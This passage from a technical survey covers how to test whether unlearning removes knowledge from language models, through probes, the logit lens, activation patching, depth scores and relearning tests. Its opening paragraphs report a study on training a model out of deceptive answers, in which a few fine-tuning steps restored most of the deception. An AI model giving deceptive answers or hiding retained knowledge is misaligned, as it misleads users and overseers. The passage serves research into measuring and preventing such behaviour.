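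The models' behaviour also shows that a domain probe reveals little about whether a model uses the information the probe detects. After the training, QwQ kept only 2 of 30 secrets that its system prompt told it to keep, down from 27. It followed 74.8% of harmless formatting instructions in the system prompt, down from 94.2%. A probe could still distinguish the two contexts almost perfectly from QwQ's activations, but the model acted on the context much less often, and tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not detect the loss. A second method, PACT, trains the model to acknowledge the pressure in its reasoning before answering honestly, and adds harmless system-prompt tasks as retain data. With PACT, QwQ kept 28 of the 30 secrets and gave deceptive answers 1.0% of the time.

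Neither method made the change durable. After counterfactual distillation, ten training steps on pairs from the forget set raised the share of QwQ's answers flagged as deceptive from 1.1% to 65.2%. Tang and Khanna suggest that a few steps are enough to cancel the shift in the late layers. Their probe results fit this explanation, but testing it directly would require reversing the shift at layer 56 without retraining and measuring whether the deceptive answers return.

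## Finding the layers that supply the target knowledge

An answer probe may predict a person's birth city from the activations at layer 10 even if no later layer uses that information. To find out which layers supply the model's answer, the tester has to change an activation and see whether the output changes.

### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set contained only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A comparison set of the same size had mixed tenses. They then trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations. For one recurrent network, an older design than today's language models, probe accuracy was 82.8% after the past-tense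 training and 82.9% after the mixed training, compared with 50% by chance.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two scores fell to about 63% and 64%. A second experiment showed that a network can also pick up information it doesn't need from its training data. The task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance.

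If an answer probe still succeeds after unlearning, it may have found a trace that the model doesn't use when it answers. The trace still matters to someone worried about extraction, but it doesn't show which layers the model depends on.

### Reading an activation with the logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an activation from partway up the model. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the steps are:

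1. Run the model and save the activation h_ℓ at the last token after each layer ℓ.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, φ, to each saved activation.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit.
4. Convert the logits to probabilities and record the probability of "Paris" at each layer.

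The most probable token at layer ℓ is the v that maximises

[W_U φ(h_ℓ)]_v

The logit lens can work because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an early activation is often in roughly the form that the output layer takes as input. The tester trains nothing, so there is no risk of a probe memorising its training data. However, the lens misses information in any other form. It also can't show whether later layers use the information it decodes, because it leaves the model's computation unchanged.

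### Patching in an activation from another run

Activation patching replaces an activation during a run. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, describes it as an experiment with two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
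3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token, substitute the activation saved from the Eiffel Tower run. Let the remaining layers finish as usual.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the substituted activation was enough to produce that answer in the new context. The tester repeats the third run for other layers, tokens and prompt pairs.

Some positive patching results are almost guaranteed. In models trained on synthetic facts, *Behemoth* (2026) found that patches restored the right answer at the subject's token in the first layer and at the final token in the last layer. The first-layer patch mostly restores the subject's name, and the last-layer patch replaces the output. Only patches to the layers in between can show where the model connects the subject to the answer.

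A negative result can also mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, warns that the new activation may be incompatible with its context, that several circuits may do the same job, or that the information may be spread over more than one activation. It recommends control patches with unrelated activations to measure how much any substitution disturbs the model.

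Causal tracing is a version of patching that uses one prompt and adds random noise to the subject's token vectors. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and 0.001 once the name is noisy. The tester then restores clean activations, usually over several neighbouring layers at once, and calculates how much of the loss each restoration repairs:

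tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

If restoring the activations around layer 15 raised the probability to 0.46, the effect there would be about 0.5.

Testing an intervention requires comparing two models rather than two prompts. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes cross-model patching, in which the tester runs both models on the same prompt and copies activations from one into the other.

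### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues use cross-model patching to calculate the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which runs from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (erased as thoroughly as if the model had never learned it). The calculation uses three models: the full model, trained on all the data; a never-taught reference, trained without the forget set; and the unlearned model, made by applying the intervention to the full model.

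The test uses 400 forget questions from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Each answer has a target phrase, such as "historical fiction" after "predominantly writes in the genre of". The tester feeds in the question and the correct answer together, and records the log-probability that the full model gives each token of the target phrase. Because the earlier tokens are always correct, one wrong prediction doesn't affect the scores of later tokens.

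Stage 1 finds the layers that encode the fact. The full model processes the text again, but at layer ℓ the tester replaces the activations that predict the target tokens with those from the never-taught reference. The average loss of log-probability over the T target tokens is

Δ₁(ℓ) = (1/T) Σ_t [s_full(t) − s_never(t, ℓ)]

where s_full(t) is the original log-probability of token t and s_never(t, ℓ) is its value after the patch. A large Δ₁ means that the full model's activations at that layer carry something the never-taught reference lacks. Stage 2 does the same with the unlearned model's activations:

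Δ₂(ℓ) = (1/T) Σ_t [s_full(t) − s_unlearned(t, ℓ)]

The ratio of the two losses, limited to the range from 0 to 1, measures erasure at that layer:

r(ℓ) = clip(Δ₂(ℓ) / Δ₁(ℓ), 0, 1)

The score for the question is a weighted average over the knowledge-encoding layers, which are those where Δ₁ is greater than 0.05:

UDS = Σ Δ₁(ℓ) r(ℓ) / Σ Δ₁(ℓ)

The model's score is the average over all questions that have at least one such layer.

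A Δ₁ of 0.05 means that the typical probability of a target token fell by about 5%. The threshold prevents division by numbers close to zero, and its exact value made little difference to which questions counted. Six of the 400 questions had no qualifying layer at thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, and 14 had none at 0.10. At 0.05, an average of 10.9 of the model's 16 layers qualified. The weighting gives a layer with a Δ₁ of 1.7 as much influence as 34 layers with a Δ₁ of 0.05.

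Early layers tend to have low values, probably because the patch leaves the question's tokens unchanged. Later layers of the full model can retrieve the fact again from the author's name. A layer that fails the threshold may therefore contain the fact at another token.

### Why the logit lens and patching can disagree

Lee and colleagues work through one question whose answer is "historical fiction". The unlearned model was trained with IdkDPO, which trains a model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. They scored its erasure with UDS and with a logit-lens version of the same formula. The logit-lens version compares how well the answer can be decoded from each model's activations using the full model's output layer. The table shows about half of the layers from 5 upwards. None of layers 0 to 4 passed the threshold on either measure.

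| Layer | Δ₁, logit lens | Δ₁, patching | Δ₂, logit lens | Δ₂, patching | Ratio, logit lens | Ratio, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | below threshold | 0.250 | – | 0.667 | – |
| 7 | 0.312 | 0.053 | 0.812 | −0.059 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 1.375 | 0.346 | 1.375 | 0.039 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 1.250 | 0.838 | 2.062 | 0.088 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 0.926 | 1.299 | 2.465 | 0.299 | 1.000 | 0.230 |
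| 15 | 1.713 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

The patching score for these rows is the sum of each ratio times its Δ₁, divided by the sum of the Δ₁ values, which is 0.862 / 4.249, or 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.76 for the logit-lens rows. With every layer included, the scores are 0.209 for patching and 0.801 for the logit lens, so the fact appears mostly intact under patching but mostly erased under the logit lens.

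Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to shifted representations. Suppose the output layer reads an answer from the first number of an activation, and unlearning changes the activation from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The logit lens then misses the answer, but a later layer can recover it by copying the second number into the first. Patching runs the full model's remaining layers, which can realign the activation in this way, while the lens skips them. At layer 15 no layers remain, so the two methods perform the same calculation and give identical results.

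The unclipped numbers fit this explanation. At layer 13, the logit-lens gap is 2.465 for the unlearned model and 0.926 for the never-taught reference. If the unlearned model's activation had only lost the fact, it should resemble the reference's. The answer is much harder to read from it, so the activation has probably moved elsewhere in activation space. Clipping gives a ratio of 1 whether the fact was lost or the activation moved, so a tester should inspect the raw values before calling a layer erased.

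### How the score compared with other metrics

Lee and colleagues compared 20 metrics on TOFU, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model. To test whether each metric detects knowledge, they used 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. To test robustness, they took 150 unlearned models made by eight methods and either compressed their weights to four bits or fine-tuned them on the forget set for one pass. Each metric's robustness score included only models that kept at least 80% of their general performance and that the metric had classed as unlearned.

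| Metric | Detecting knowledge (AUROC) | Stability under compression | Stability under relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest. Truth ratio compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two models arrange the same examples. Here it measures how far unlearning has moved the model's arrangement towards that of a reference model that was never taught the knowledge. CKA detects knowledge poorly because an intervention can rearrange activations without removing a fact. The overall score is the harmonic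 mean of detection and robustness, so it is low if either is low.

Stability under relearning compares two changes in a metric. If d_u is the change in the unlearned model's score after fine-tuning and d_n is the change in the never-taught reference's, then

stability = 1 − |d_u − d_n| / (|d_u| + |d_n|)

If relearning changes the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.1, stability is 1 − 0.5/0.7, or 0.29. This rule penalises an answer-based metric for correctly recording that the unlearned model has started to answer again. A low score is a good reason not to use such a metric to predict what relearning will reveal, but the metric may still have described the model's answers correctly before relearning.

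The detection test has a different weakness, which is that none of its 60 models had learned the facts and then had them suppressed. Some had been trained on the forget set and the others had not, so the test shows only that UDS can tell these two groups apart. Measuring UDS's accuracy on suppressed knowledge would require models in which the knowledge is known to be suppressed, such as those Kaleem made by freezing the lower layers.

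Lee and colleagues offer a UDS of 0.77, the cut-off that best separated the two groups of models, as a reference threshold for calling a model erased. One of their results is a reason not to use it alone. A model unlearned with UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own outputs with the forget answers made less likely, had a UDS of 0.871 but scored only 0.091 on a combination of membership inference attacks, where 1 means that the attacks give the same result as on the never-taught reference. Its outputs therefore still differed from those of a model that had never learned the material, even though its activations passed the patching test.

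Few developers have a reference model for a real system that was never taught the target knowledge. Stage 2 can run without one by averaging Δ₂ over all layers and questions. This average ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation of 0.994). All 150 shared the same full model and forget set, so stage 1 supplied the same baseline for each. Stage 2 alone can therefore help a developer choose between methods on one forget set, but it doesn't establish how large Δ₂ must be to count as removal.

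### Differences between types of question

A model's UDS can vary widely between questions, which the average doesn't show. Lee and colleagues split the scores of one model unlearned with IdkNLL, which fine-tunes the model to answer forget questions with "I don't know".

| Type of answer | Questions | Mean UDS |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
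| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |
| All | 361 | 0.076 |

They suggest that "I don't know" negates a yes-or-no answer and so changes deeper layers, whereas it is unrelated in meaning to a name or a title.

The position of the answer is another possible explanation. In the paper's example of a yes-or-no answer, the target word "Yes" comes first in the response, where the training teaches the model to say "I don't know". The examples of the other types have an opening such as "The author's full name is" before the target, so the target comes after the point that the training changed most. A tester could separate the two explanations by putting "The answer is" before each yes or no and measuring again. The figure of 0.624 is also uncertain because the group has only 21 questions.

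This is a reason to report UDS separately for each answer type in a forget and retain test. A forget set with many yes-or-no questions would have made this model's unlearning look much more thorough.

### Patching into a model that never learned the fact

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TULIP* that success in a patching experiment such as causal tracing doesn't prove that the patched activation carried the target fact. The model that receives the activation may already have learned the fact, so its later layers could complete the answer by themselves.

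Their alternative is to transplant activations into a model that was never taught the forget set. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and another on everything except the forget set. For each token of a forget answer, they ran the never-taught copy on the text so far and replaced its activation at the last position with the taught copy's activation from the same layer. The never-taught copy predicted 61% of the tokens by itself and 100% with the transplanted activation. It could predict 61% without help because it had the preceding words of the answer and many tokens are ordinary phrasing.

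The transplant should succeed at the last layer, because the activation there is already the taught copy's finished output. How early it starts to work is more informative. Kim and colleagues define the formation–readout boundary as the earliest layer at which the transplant succeeds and after which it succeeds at every later layer. If it worked at layers 12, 15 and all layers after 15, but failed at 13 and 14, the boundary would be 15. The model forms the answer in the layers up to the boundary, and later layers only convert it into output. The boundary varied widely between tokens, so a single layer can't represent a whole forget set.

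UDS uses a recipient that has learned the facts, so the objection applies to it too, but Stage 1 largely answers it. If the full model could complete a fact whatever activation it received, patching in the never-taught reference's activations would barely degrade its output, so Δ₁ would be small and the layer would get little or no weight. In the "historical fiction" example, patching at layer 13 degraded the output by 1.299 with the never-taught activations and by 0.299 with the unlearned ones. The recipient was the same both times, so its own knowledge can't explain the difference.

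But the unlearned activation might contain only a cue, such as the author's identity in a form that the full model's later layers can use to look up the genre. UDS would then count the fact as recoverable even though the activation didn't contain the answer. A tester who has a reference model that was never taught the fact can check for this by transplanting the unlearned model's activations into that model. If the answer appears, the activation contained it. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, because the reference model's later layers may be unable to correct for how unlearning shifted the activation.

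Stage 1 also assumes that the full model and the never-taught reference are compatible, because otherwise any foreign activation would lower the probability. Lee and colleagues' validation partly supports this assumption. A separately trained one-billion-parameter model that had seen 90% of the forget set scored 0.153, not far above the 0.10 expected if only the missing facts mattered. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.101. Testers can check compatibility in a similar way by running stage 1 on retain facts, which both models have learned. A large Δ₁ on those facts would suggest incompatibility.

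Kim and colleagues also found that, without a never-taught model, the logit lens locates the boundary more accurately than two newer lenses that require training. This doesn't conflict with Lee and colleagues' example, because Kim and colleagues read the model's activations before unlearning, when the activations are still in the form that its output layer was trained to decode.

### Does the location of knowledge show where to edit?

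The layer where a model stores a fact seems a natural place to change that fact. ROME, a method for replacing one fact with another, edits the MLP at layer 6 of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, because causal tracing showed large average effects in the early layers.

Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and then used ROME to write in a false answer at each one. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

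ROME's average score on this measure was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The experiments also covered other editing methods, other measures of success, and tasks closer to unlearning, such as erasing a fact. Tracing results were related to editing success in one variant, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

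Part of the reason may be that patching locates information in activations, while editing changes weights. As *Weight Patching* notes, activation patching identifies where a signal starts to affect the output. The weights that produced the signal may be in earlier layers.

Later work on unlearning is divided over whether localization helps. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran controlled experiments and rejected the assumption that modifying specific parameters is an effective way to remove knowledge. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem is with methods that trace the output, which tend to find the components that extract an answer. If the fact is still in the residual stream, an attacker could extract it by another route. They therefore propose editing the earlier MLPs that look the fact up, which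 they locate partly with probes.

TULIP is evidence that choosing where to intervene can help. This unlearning method uses the logit lens to estimate each token's boundary, then trains the activation there to have no component in the direction of the answer's row in the unembedding matrix. Moving the intervention to an earlier or later layer made the forgetting worse. Gradient difference scored 0.944 on retained and general knowledge when applied at the estimated boundaries, up from 0.797. These comparisons come from single runs. The boundary and the training objective also both depend on the unembedding matrix, so the benefit may come from matching one to the other. Compressing the TULIP-trained model's weights to four bits lowered its forget quality, which measures how closely its outputs match those of a model never taught the target knowledge, from 0.89 to 0.30.

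Overlap between facts may matter as much as their location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. All three methods worked better on models whose forget and retain knowledge shared less structure. The layer that supplies the target knowledge may also hold facts the model should retain.

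### A model whose storage location is known

All these studies infer where a model stores its knowledge, and using one attribution method to check another only shows whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location before training. They divided invented people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly selected 5% of the weights, leaving out a few parts of the model such as the last two layers. When the training text was about a person, only the weights assigned to that person's group could change. Ordinary text updated all the weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set.

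They then measured whether unlearning methods changed the right weights. Localisation precision is the AUROC for distinguishing the forget groups' weights from all others by how unlearning changed them, so 0.5 means no targeting. On email addresses in a one-billion-parameter model, SimNPO, a variant of NPO, had the highest precision of the three existing methods, at 0.515. It also forgot the addresses almost as well as a method that was given their location, so forgetting in the outputs was almost no evidence that a method had reached the stored facts.

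OracleGrad, the method with that advantage, applies gradient difference only to the forget groups' weights, so its precision of 0.915 is largely a result of its design. Boglioni and colleagues also fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's details and then tried 200 times to extract each forgotten address. OracleGrad leaked the fewest addresses. On the numerical details, however, SimNPO resisted the attack equally well, and MemFlex, which changes only modules it identifies from gradients, leaked no phone numbers from the seven-billion-parameter model.

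OracleGrad and SimNPO also have different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. Gradient difference confined to an equally large random set of weights would be a better control. The retain questions always concern a different type of detail from the forget questions, because some methods performed poorly when both sets covered the same type. A method could therefore spare the retain set by responding to the type of detail in the question. Each group's weights are scattered through nearly all the layers, so LACUNA can test whether a method changes the right weights but not whether a tester has found the right layer.

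It also stores forget and retain facts more separately than ordinary training is likely to. Boglioni and colleagues accept that most models may not keep a memory in one place. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, much as Shilov and colleagues did with biology.

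## Telling removed knowledge from hidden knowledge

Suppose that after unlearning, an answer probe still gives the right birth city for 15% of the forget people. To interpret this score, the tester has to know what a model without the knowledge would score. The tester therefore compares it with the score of a never-taught reference, a model trained the same way but without the forget data.

### Why chance and zero are the wrong targets

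Chance is the wrong target for unlearning when a model can partly work out the answers. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) measured this on TOFU's invented authors, using the loss on the correct answer in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. A model that had never seen the forget authors had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on their questions, compared with about 8 on new questions from outside the dataset. It could predict much of each forget answer from the style of the other authors' answers. If unlearning raised the loss on the forget questions to 8, the model would do worse on them than one that had never seen those authors.

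Zero accuracy is also the wrong target, because if a model always ranks the right option last, an attacker can recover every answer by choosing the least likely option. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) checks for this in a model that takes images and text. After unlearning, the model ranked the right answer to a four-option question first, second, third and fourth 15.8%, 30.0%, 30.0% and 24.2% of the time. An attacker who picks the last option will therefore do about as well as chance, which is 25%. One who discards the first option and guesses among the other three will do slightly better, at 28%.

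Equal probabilities are not the right target either, because a model that never learned a fact can still favor a wrong answer. A model that spread its guesses evenly over 12 cities would give the right one a log-probability of ln(1/12), or −2.5. Kaleem's GPT-2, which was taught the retain people's cities but never the forget people's, averaged −9.0. Its training probably taught it to name a city confidently, so it put most of the probability on a wrong one.

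One never-taught model is only one sample, because retraining with different random choices gives a slightly different model. Yang and Yeung retrained their never-taught reference models three times in each of five model families. The loss on nine out of ten facts differed between retrainings by less than 0.93 nats in the median family and less than 2.92 in the noisiest. If an unlearned model's loss differs from the reference's by less than the retrainings differ from each other, it is as close to the reference as another retrained model would be.

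### Placing a model between never-taught and taught

Kaleem converts each test's average score, d̄, into a position between two reference models:

position = (d̄_unlearned − d̄_never-taught) / (d̄_taught − d̄_never-taught)

Probe accuracy can be rescaled so that the never-taught model is at 0 and the taught model, which has the knowledge, is at 1. For example, if an answer probe is right 10% of the time on the never-taught model, 85% on the taught model and 25% on the unlearned one, the unlearned model's position is (25 − 10) / (85 − 10), or 0.20. This doesn't mean that 20% of the facts survived, because the same average could come from a few people whose cities are easy to decode or from a faint trace of everyone's.

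A position can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unreliable when the two reference models have similar scores. If the never-taught model scored 10% and the other reference model scored 12%, an unlearned model at 13% would have a position of 1.5, although it scored only three points above the never-taught model.

The tester should also check any pass mark on both reference models before applying it to an unlearned model. Yang and Yeung first tried fixed limits on retain loss and on the change left after relearning the forget facts. They tested nine small models with five random seeds each, and the never-taught reference met all their criteria in only one of the 45 cases. The taught model, which had lost nothing, exceeded the limit on retain loss in 41 cases. The limits were too strict for the task, so an unlearned model's failure to meet them showed nothing about the unlearning.

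### Test models whose state is known

A test of whether knowledge has been removed needs to be checked on models whose knowledge is already known. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) developed the comparison of 30 taught and 30 never-taught models that Lee and colleagues later used. It appears in *OpenUnlearning*, a benchmark for unlearning methods and metrics. ROUGE, which counts the words a model's answer shares with the correct one, distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.79. An answer can share many words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong.

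Neither group contains suppressed knowledge, so Kaleem built three kinds of test model from GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B:

- **Present.** The taught model learned the cities of all the forget and retain people. GPT-2 needed four passes through the training sentences and Qwen3 needed three. Both then answered every forget question correctly.
- **Absent.** The never-taught model started from the same original weights and trained for the same number of passes, without the 432 of the 972 training sentences that were about forget people. Kaleem trained three for each architecture, with different random seeds. They named the right city for 2 to 6% of the forget people.
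- **Suppressed.** This model began as the taught model and then went through NPO with its lower layers frozen, so those layers still encode the cities. In GPT-2, NPO could change only the last layer in one version and the last three in another. In Qwen3, it could change only the last or the last seven of 28.

### Comparing models at a matched operating point

Longer unlearning usually causes both more forgetting and more damage. A comparison between a lightly trained NPO model and a heavily trained RMU model would therefore mix the effects of the method with those of the amount of training. Kaleem saved each model at regular intervals and used the earliest version that met three conditions:

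- It answered at most 15% of the forget questions correctly.
- It kept at least 80% of the taught model's accuracy on the retain questions.
- Its perplexity on general sentences was at most 1.2 times the taught model's.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the last condition allows that loss to rise by ln 1.2, or 0.18 nats.

All the suppressed models met the conditions, but few of the ordinary unlearning runs did. Gradient difference never qualified on either model. On GPT-2, two of three NPO runs qualified and no RMU run did. On Qwen3, no learning rate produced a qualifying NPO run in the first experiment, so Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 1.35 and got three qualifying runs, one of which would also have met the original limit. RMU qualified on Qwen3 only after Kaleem extended its training from 600 to 1,500 steps, and it passed narrowly, with 14.9% of forget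 questions correct and perplexity at 1.195 times the taught model's.

The results therefore describe the least unlearning that passes the three conditions. A later version might have lost more of the knowledge, probably with more damage.

### Relearning as a test of removal

Kaleem fine-tuned each unlearned model on the birthplaces of half the forget people and tested it on the other half. Testing on the same people would show little, since the fine-tuning could have taught the model those facts again. The cities were arbitrary, so the 24 birthplaces used in training give no clue to the others. If accuracy rises on the people left out, the information must already have been in the weights.

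Any training on birthplace sentences might change the answers, so a control run fine-tunes the model on never-taught people instead. In a made-up example, accuracy on the 24 people left out starts at 12%. It rises to 45% after training on the other forget people and to 15% after training on never-taught people. The relearning gain is the difference between those two results, 30 points. It should be about zero in a model that never learned the facts.

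### Probes and relearning disagree

The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen3 against one never-taught model. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and lower values mean the model tends to score below the never-taught one. The range for relearning in the suppressed models also includes GPT-2.

| Test | Other never-taught models | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probe, last layer | 0.46–0.55 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
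| Logit lens, highest value in the middle layers | 0.46–0.55 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | not measured | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

All three tests detect the suppressed facts, which the models' answers did not reveal. The tests give conflicting results for the ordinary methods. For RMU, the probe result is the same as for a never-taught model, but relearning restores the facts at least as readily as in the suppressed models, and the logit lens finds a partial trace of them. For NPO, the lens result falls below the never-taught level, so NPO pushed the right city down in the middle of the network as well as at the output.

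Kaleem concludes that RMU and NPO both look like removal on the probes but not on relearning. The evidence is much stronger for RMU. On Qwen3, NPO's AUROC is about 0.6 on both tests. The tests disagree only on the position scale, where NPO is at 0.01 to 0.11 for probes (at layer 21) and 0.70 to 0.84 for relearning. That scale is unreliable for relearning, where RMU and one of the suppressed models are at 3.2. The taught model has little room to improve because it already knows the cities, which probably makes the denominator small. On GPT-2, the two NPO runs scored 0.52 to 0.61 on probes and 0.69 and 0.61 on relearning. Kaleem ran relearning on only one never-taught model, so we don't know how much the gain varies by chance.

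The two tests can disagree because a probe measures what the model computes for a particular prompt, whereas relearning measures what its weights can compute after a small change. If unlearning stops the person's name from triggering a lookup but leaves the stored link between name and city, the city doesn't appear in the activations, so a probe can't detect it. A little fine-tuning could then restore the lookup for everyone. Kaleem similarly suggests that the weights may remain close to the taught model's even when the activations carry no linear signal.

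*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* gives evidence that a model can retain knowledge that its outputs don't show. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and a second on English alone. They then trained the first to copy the second's next-token probabilities on both languages, until the difference was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the first learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the second. The same thing happened with multiplication and division.

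Matching a never-taught model's outputs almost perfectly is therefore not enough to show that knowledge was removed. But the Korean test measures a broad skill, and the copy's head start may have come from general features of the language rather than from particular remembered content. Kaleem's test is better at ruling out that explanation, because a model can't work out an arbitrary birth city from general features.

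Which result matters more depends on the threat. If outsiders can fine-tune the model, as they can when its weights are public, the developer can't claim the knowledge was removed based on a probe alone.

Kaleem's single-author study tested two small models (124 million and 596 million parameters) on 48 forget facts with one-token answers. Its suppressed models also cover only one kind of hiding. Their lower layers still write the city into the residual stream, where probes are applied. The experiment shows that probes detect this kind of suppression, but they may miss other kinds, possibly including those produced by NPO and RMU.

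### Over-suppression

Every unlearned model in Kaleem's experiment avoided the right city, as the suppressed models did. This is called over-suppression. Compared with a never-taught model, the unlearned models all had an AUROC between 0.10 and 0.17 for the log-probability of the right city. On Qwen3, different never-taught models ranged from 0.37 to 0.63, so random variation between training runs can't explain the unlearned models' low scores.

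Some of the fall is general damage, which shows up in the results for the never-taught control people. The table shows how far, in nats, four models fell below the never-taught reference.

| Model | Fall for never-taught people | Extra fall for forget people | Total for forget people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, NPO (first run) | 15.9 | 7.8 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3, NPO (first run) | 11.4 | 26.2 | 37.6 |
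| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3, suppressed (only last layer trained) | 20.6 | 38.8 | 59.4 |

In GPT-2, two thirds of NPO's effect on the log-probability also occurred for people the model had never been trained on. RMU had a smaller effect, most of which was specific to the people in the forget set.

The tester can also measure how the probabilities of the other 11 cities changed for the same person. If all 12 probabilities fell by similar amounts, the model may only have learned not to name cities for certain people. If the probability of the correct city fell much further than the rest, the model must still link that person to that city, since it could not otherwise lower that city's probability in particular.

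Yang and Yeung also found over-suppression in tests that used invented facts and a reference model trained without them. Gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on forget facts far beyond the reference's level. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between their outputs and the reference's was about 5 to 7, compared with 2 to 4 for two methods that try to restore the model's earlier behaviour. One of these trains the model to reproduce its original predictions on the forget facts, and the other subtracts the weight change caused by learning those facts.

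However, the figure Kaleem cites from Yang and Yeung's paper as the same effect is evidence of the opposite. Yang and Yeung report models that scored 2.82 nats below the never-learned level. The score is a loss, so those models gave the right answers a higher probability than a model that had never learned them would, which means they still had some of the knowledge. They had counted as adequate under a common criterion because it compared them with the reference only on phrasings used in training, and the knowledge showed up on new phrasings.

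After unlearning, a model can score below the never-taught level on one phrasing of a fact and above it on another. Among the models made by gradient ascent, NPO and a third method that trains on particular phrasings, 77 to 87% still showed knowledge of the forget facts on new phrasings. The tester should report the two sets of phrasings separately, because the errors could cancel out in an average and make the model appear to match the never-taught level exactly.

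A match on the probabilities is also easy to fake. Yang and Yeung took the taught model and subtracted 10 from its output scores for the tokens of the forget answers, which leaves all the knowledge in place. In 12 of 45 cases, this happened to bring the answers' probabilities close to the never-taught level, and the model passed every test that didn't involve further training. The absence of over-suppression is therefore only weak evidence of removal, even though over-suppression is good evidence that something other than removal has happened.

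### Answers that a trained decoder can recover

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives a mathematical reason why outputs can hide knowledge. Adding the same number to every token's score leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (a, s), and the scores for three tokens are

(a + 2s, 2s, −a + 2s)

With a = 1 and s = 0, the scores are (1, 0, −1), which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With s = 5, the scores are (11, 10, 9) and the probabilities are the same. So s could encode someone's birth city without affecting the model's output.

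The paper's theorem extends this to directions that the output layer almost ignores. Let S be the sensitive answer, R the last activation, Z the output token and C the preceding text. If moving along a direction changes the scores by a nearly equal amount, with an error of at most ε per unit, then

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ_S) / τ²)

Here, I is mutual information, μ_S is the average position along the direction when the answer is S, and τ² is the variance of the noise around that average. N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. If μ_S is normally distributed with variance 9, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the output contains at most 0.0009 nats of information about the answer, while the activation contains at least 1.15.

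The lower bound requires answers that vary continuously. For a fixed list such as 12 cities, N is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, although the example with (a, s) shows that the conclusion can still hold. The theorem shows that a model could hide knowledge in this way, but not that unlearning methods do so. This kind of hiding would not defeat an ordinary linear probe, which could read s directly.

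To test real unlearning methods, the researchers used decoders that produce answers from each layer's activations. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's output layer. The researchers trained it on 80% of the forget questions and scored it on the other 20%. Across TOFU, news articles and hazardous biology, the decoders recovered more from most unlearned models' activations than appeared in the models' own answers. On one news question, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder three layers from the end gave the right answer, 2005.

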